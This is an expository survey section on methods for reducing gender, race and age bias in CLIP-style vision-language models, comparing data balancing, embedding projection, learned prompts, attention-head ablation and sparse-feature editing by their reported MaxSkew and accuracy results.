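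## Methods for removing stereotyped associations

SafeSteer made a pointing model fairer by retraining the layers where its bias arose. Methods for CLIP-style encoders act on the training data, the text embeddings, both the text and image embeddings, or parts of the image encoder. Researchers mostly judge these methods by how much they reduce accuracy and by MaxSkew, which measures how overrepresented the most favoured group is in search results.

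### Balancing the training data

A developer who trains a model can change the mix of pictures it learns from. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested this at Google DeepMind by training more than 150 models. Their algorithm gives each image-text pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, the chance of keeping it. Let $s$ be 1 if a pair shows or mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, let $\pi$ be the desired share of women, and let $y$ be 1 if the pair concerns a given occupation. The weights must bring two averages close to zero:

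$$\mathbb{E}[q(s-\pi)]\approx 0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[q(s-\pi)\,y]\approx 0$$

The first condition balances the whole collection, and the second balances each occupation. If the target is 50%, balancing a collection with 900 pictures of female nurses and 100 of male nurses would keep all the pictures of men and about 100 of the pictures of women. Under the PMI result, an ideal CLIP trained on data that met both conditions would show no gap between women and men for "nurse".

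Balancing the training data reduced the bias in real models but did not eliminate it. It weakened CLIP's general preference for the label "man" over "woman" on ImageNet pictures, as well as the links between perceived gender and occupation. CLIP could still tell women from men about as well as before. Because these models differed in their training data, the experiment is better evidence that captions cause the bias than the correlations found in LAION-400M are.

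The model's general preference for "man" depended mainly on the data it was trained on last, even if that was only a tenth of its training. Its occupational stereotypes changed gradually with the share of training spent on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. A short round of extra training on balanced data would therefore reduce these stereotypes less than balancing the data from the start.

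Balancing occupations by gender can still leave indirect links between the two. CLIP may associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to break the link between gender and related things such as computers and briefcases. This further reduced the general preference for "man" but left the links between gender and occupation worse than simple balancing did, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

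Balancing the training data improved image classification but worsened retrieval, the matching of pictures with their captions. The balancing algorithm had removed many pictures of people, who are rare in ImageNet but common in retrieval tests. With SigLIP and better-filtered data, balancing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5% and improved retrieval slightly.

To measure the remaining bias in SigLIP, the researchers tested whether it matched a given occupation to a woman or a man. On FairFace pictures, balancing changed the split for the most skewed occupation from about 69/31 to 65/35. Balancing is therefore worth doing when training a new model, but it left most of the skew for that occupation in place.

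### Projecting out a direction

People who can't retrain a model can edit its embeddings instead. Suppose $w$ is a vector of length 1 that points from "man" towards "woman" in the shared space. Projection subtracts the part of an embedding $v$ that lies along $w$:

$$Pv=(I-ww^{\top})v=v-(w\cdot v)\,w$$

In a simplified space with only two dimensions, gender and nursing, where positive gender values mean "woman", the text "a nurse" might lie at (0.28, 0.96), a photograph of a female nurse at (0.6, 0.8) and one of a male nurse at (−0.6, 0.8). The text has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the photograph of the woman and 0.60 with that of the man. Projection sets the text's gender value to 0, and rescaling the text to length 1 puts it at (0, 1). Its similarity to both photographs is now 0.80, so a search for nurses no longer ranks the woman above the man.

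*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* finds the directions from phrases such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", without any photographs or training. If the embeddings of these phrases are the columns of a matrix $A$, the projection is

$$P_0=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

A few phrases are a noisy guide to gender, so the method then adjusts the projection. It takes a set $S$ of text pairs that should mean the same once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", and minimises

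$$\lVert P-P_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lVert Pz_i-Pz_j\rVert^2$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the embeddings of a pair and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment makes a large difference. On the CelebA test of blond hair, plain projection lowered a large CLIP model's worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 71.1%, while the adjusted version raised it to 76.1%. Average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.2%.

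In searches of FairFace with ten adjectives, the adjusted projection reduced gender MaxSkew from 0.206 to 0.102 in a small CLIP model, but only from 0.206 to 0.200 in the large one. It reduced racial MaxSkew in the large model from 0.768 to 0.461.

These gains don't reliably extend to other words. *SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested projection on another CLIP model with a longer list of queries. Gender MaxSkew fell from 0.229 to 0.154 for adjectives but rose from 0.337 to 0.374 for occupations. Projecting out race raised racial MaxSkew for occupations from 0.574 to 0.753.

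### Queries that ask for a woman

Projection can also erase an attribute that the user specified. In the two-dimensional example, the text "a female nurse" might lie at (0.8, 0.6). Projection and rescaling move it to (0, 1) as well, so it becomes identical to "a nurse".

Hirota and colleagues tested the projected text encoder in Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text embeddings. When prompts asked for a woman in some occupation, the share of pictures showing a woman fell from 100% to 58%. For prompts that asked for a man, the share showing a man fell from 100% to 79%.

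SANER is designed to change only the embeddings of texts that don't mention gender. It takes a caption such as "A woman is eating salad" and replaces "woman" with "person". A small network added to the frozen text encoder then learns to adjust the neutral caption's embedding until it is equally similar to those of the "woman" and "man" versions. Other loss terms keep the embeddings of the original captions close to what they were. The method requires lists of gendered words but no gender labels for pictures.

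SANER lowered gender MaxSkew for occupations from 0.337 to 0.145, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 65.4% to 65.2%. With SANER, Stable Diffusion again produced the requested gender every time. SANER clearly improves on projection because it treats prompts that specify an attribute differently from prompts that don't. It reduced skew less for race and age. Racial MaxSkew for occupations fell from 0.574 to 0.457, and age MaxSkew fell from 1.211 to 1.126.

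### Biases that projection enlarges

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, trace this to the rescaling. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ stand for two racial groups and lie at right angles to everything that projection removed, then

$$\cos(Pv,d_1)-\cos(Pv,d_2)=\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert Pv\rVert}\left[\cos(v,d_1)-\cos(v,d_2)\right]$$

Projection shortens the vector, so the fraction is greater than 1 and the racial gap grows. If a text vector of length 1 loses a gender component of 0.6, its remaining length is 0.8 and the gap grows by 25%.

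The growth can be much larger when the projection removes whole phrases, which share content unrelated to gender. In the hair-colour test, each label had a cosine of at least 0.83 with one of the phrases for men and women. Projecting out both phrases therefore left at most 56% of the label's length, and rescaling multiplied what remained by at least 1.8. This may also help explain why plain projection did poorly in that test.

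Rescaling alone can't reorder image search results, since it multiplies every photograph's similarity to the query by the same number. But once gender information is removed, race can account for more of the remaining differences between photographs. In zero-shot classification, rescaling directly affects the results because it multiplies some labels' similarity scores by larger numbers than others.

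Gerych and colleagues propose a rotation instead. They replace the part that projection removes with a vector of the same length that is equally similar to "man" and "woman". The embedding keeps its length, so biases at right angles to gender don't change. In FairFace, the directions for gender and race were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.03. But like projection, the rotation makes every text equally similar to both genders, including a text that specifies a woman.

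A single direction may also miss part of an attribute. *IndicFairFace* (2026), which tackles geographical bias in pictures of Indian faces, describes repeated projection. This involves training a classifier to find a direction, removing that direction, and continuing until a new classifier does no better than chance. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* also removes several directions, then adds back an average of embeddings whose perceived gender, race or age a classifier had trouble predicting. According to this paper, removing too few directions leaves some of the attribute behind, while removing more can damage other meanings. Even after projection makes word embeddings neutral along the gender direction, gender bias can remain in the distances between them. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* cites this problem as its reason for not using projection.

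### Learned prompts

*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* leaves both encoders unchanged and puts two learned vectors in front of the text query. During training, a classifier predicts the perceived gender of the person in a photograph from the photograph's similarity to ten phrases, such as "a photo of a smart person". Training adjusts the vectors to make the classifier fail.

The simplest way to stop the classifier from working is to make the similarities carry no information. When stopping it was the only training goal, gender MaxSkew fell by 69%, but the chance of finding the right picture for a caption among the top five results fell from 85.9% to 64.2%. The researchers therefore added CLIP's usual matching task, using captioned photographs from Flickr. With both goals, MaxSkew fell from 0.233 to 0.113, ImageNet accuracy fell by about 1%, and retrieval rose to 88.5%. Vectors trained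 only on the matching task reached 90.6%, so removing bias still lowered retrieval by about two percentage points.

The method reduced bias mainly for adjectives, the kind of word used in training. When Hirota and colleagues retested it, gender MaxSkew fell from 0.229 to 0.123 for adjectives, but only from 0.337 to 0.299 for occupations, and it rose slightly for activities. On UTKFace, another set of photographs, MaxSkew fell by 37%, but a second measure, which averages the imbalance over the whole ranking, rose by 17%.

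Vectors trained to reduce only gender bias also reduced racial MaxSkew by 40%. By contrast, the altered model in the So-B-IT audit had the least gender bias but the most racial bias.

### Correcting images and text together

Editing only the text embeddings or only the image embeddings can weaken correct matches. In the nurse example, the text "a female nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the photograph of a female nurse. Projecting the gender component out of the text embedding alone lowers this to 0.80, because the photograph's embedding still has a gender component.

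An earlier method, CLIP-clip, finds the coordinates of the image embeddings that reveal most about gender, then deletes them from both image and text embeddings. Because of the mismatch between modalities, the same coordinates may not contain the bias in text, so deleting them may not remove it.

Zhang and colleagues train a small network to estimate the biased part of any image or text embedding, then subtract that part. One term in the training loss makes the biased parts of an image and its caption similar, so that the network removes similar information from both. Another term makes captions such as "a photo of a male dancer" and "a photo of a female dancer" interchangeable while preserving their matches with pictures. The training photographs need labels for the attribute in question.

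A method trained on cropped faces reduced gender MaxSkew in a mid-sized CLIP model from 0.218 to 0.080 on FairFace and from 0.114 to 0.040 on UTKFace, which the network was not trained on. On FACET, a collection of full-body photographs, MaxSkew fell only from 0.478 to 0.446, so training on cropped faces apparently does little to reduce bias linked to clothes and settings.

ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.3% to 68.1%. Zhang and colleagues' table shows that retrieval of the right picture for a caption fell by 1.2 points, from 85.5% to 84.3%, although they say that both accuracy and retrieval dropped by less than one point. Without the step that aligns the two biases, retrieval fell further, to 83.4%, and MaxSkew was slightly worse at 0.095, so alignment helps modestly.

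Correcting only one side also didn't always do serious damage in their comparison. Text-only projection lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.2 points in the same model, but it improved caption-to-image search by 0.6 points. In their largest model, it lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.4 points. SANER also edits only text and loses little accuracy, so how a method edits the text seems to matter at least as much as whether it edits the images.

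### Switching off attention heads

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* looks for the attention heads in the image encoder that carry the bias. The model, an OpenCLIP version of ViT-L/14, has 384 of them. The researchers compared each head's output on pictures of an occupation with texts for that occupation and for different genders. They chose four heads with a strong link to gender and replaced each one's output with its average over all the pictures.

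They tested the model on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations from FACET and measured bias with Cramér's V. To calculate it for doctors, for example, one makes a table of perceived gender against the occupation that the model predicts. If $O$ is the number of people in a cell of the table, $E$ is the number expected if women and men received each label at the same rate, and $N$ is the total, then for two genders

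$$V=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}}$$

The sum covers all the cells. $V$ is 0 when women and men receive each label equally often and 1 when they have no labels in common.

Switching off the four heads lowered the overall $V$ for gender from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Switching off four random heads from the same layers left $V$ at 0.381 on average. The comparison somewhat favours the chosen heads, because the researchers picked the selection thresholds that gave the lowest $V$ without losing accuracy on these same photographs. But the drop was about nine times the standard deviation between random sets, so choosing the thresholds this way is unlikely to explain all of it.

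The meaning of the overall figure is less clear. The paper describes averaging $V$ over the occupations with significant gender differences, but this can't produce 0.381, since only two occupations have a $V$ above 0.3. If the figure instead comes from one table of all the photographs, it also includes real differences between the jobs of the women and men shown, so even a perfect classifier would score above zero.

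The results for doctors are easier to interpret. At first the model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses and only 13.4% as doctors. With the four heads turned off, it labelled 55.3% as nurses and 29.6% as doctors, while the results for male doctors barely changed. One head in the last layer accounted for most of the improvement. But accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points, because the model's earlier tendency to label too many people as nurses had inflated it. The researchers present the method as a way to diagnose bias, not remove it.

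Switching off three heads linked to age lowered $V$ only from 0.224 to 0.222. Among guards, the occupation with the strongest age bias, $V$ rose from 0.238 to 0.247. Age bias may be spread across many heads, or the search for age-related heads may have worked badly.

### Editing sparse features

An and colleagues switch off sparse features linked to perceived gender, race or age, then rebuild the embedding from the remaining features. Since rebuilding loses information, they mix the result $\hat v$ with the original embedding $v$:

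$$v'=\alpha\hat v+(1-\alpha)v$$

Most tests used $\alpha = 0.6$. The autoencoder can learn its features without group labels, but choosing which features to switch off requires those labels.

The next table gives gender MaxSkew for the top 1,000 FairFace results in a mid-sized CLIP model. Bend-VLM, an earlier method, adjusts each query separately. Small differences between rows mean little, because some of the numbers come from other papers.

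| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.219 | 0.335 | 0.198 | 0.325 |
| Learned prompts | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.193 | 0.287 |
| Projection | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 | 0.520 |
| Bend-VLM | 0.108 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.091 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 | – |
| Sparse features, image encoder | 0.142 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.183 |
| Sparse features, text encoder | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.081 |
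| Sparse features, both encoders | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.180 | 0.103 |

Editing sparse features in the text encoder gave the lowest score for queries about adjectives and stereotypes, but not for those about occupations or activities. Editing both encoders worked less well than editing only the text encoder, which fits Zhang and colleagues' warning that separate corrections may not match. In a larger CLIP model, however, editing the image encoder worked best for every kind of query.

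A control experiment by An and colleagues raises doubts about why the method works. Gender MaxSkew was 0.141 when they switched off random features in the image encoder and 0.139 when they switched off the features selected for gender. Nearly all the improvement for gender therefore seems to come from replacing part of the embedding with an imperfect reconstruction, not from removing "gender neurons". Switching off the selected features did help more for race, where MaxSkew was 0.558 compared with 0.610 for random features, and for age, where it was 0.832 compared with 0.958.

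The loss of accuracy depends on $\alpha$. On ImageNette, an easy test with ten kinds of object, editing the image encoder at 0.6 reduced accuracy from 99.5% to 97.5%. At 1.0, which discards the original embedding, accuracy was 59.1%. The loss at 0.6 might be larger on a harder test. The researchers chose 0.6 partly from its results on FairFace, so its scores there may slightly overstate the benefit.

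Editing embeddings with this method can also change the answers a model generates. Before the edit, LLaVA-1.5's rate of "yes" answers differed significantly between women and men on 62% of questions. Afterwards, it still differed on 50%, and the model's score on a general benchmark rose slightly.

### Combined attributes, religion and politics

Most of these experiments treat one attribute at a time. When Zhang and colleagues treated gender, race and age together, age MaxSkew fell only from 0.657 to 0.649, whereas it was 0.608 when they treated age alone. Hirota and colleagues suggest extending SANER to combinations of attributes by making a neutral caption equally similar to versions about young women, old women, young men and old men, but they have not tested this.

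None of these experiments tests whether a method removes religious or political associations, even though CLIP's link between Muslims and "terrorist" is among the strongest biases found in the model. Projecting out religion would probably worsen searches for "a mosque" or "a Muslim wedding". SANER's approach seems more promising, since it could make "a terrorist" equally similar to "a Muslim terrorist" and "a Christian terrorist" while leaving searches about religion mostly unchanged. But it would change only the text embeddings, so photographs of Middle Eastern people could still match "terrorist" too closely.

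CLIP can learn a senator's party from captions, and a user may reasonably search for "a Republican senator". A method that removes every link between faces and parties would stop CLIP from associating a stranger's face with a party, which the face doesn't reveal, but it would also remove the facts about senators. A useful test would measure both effects.
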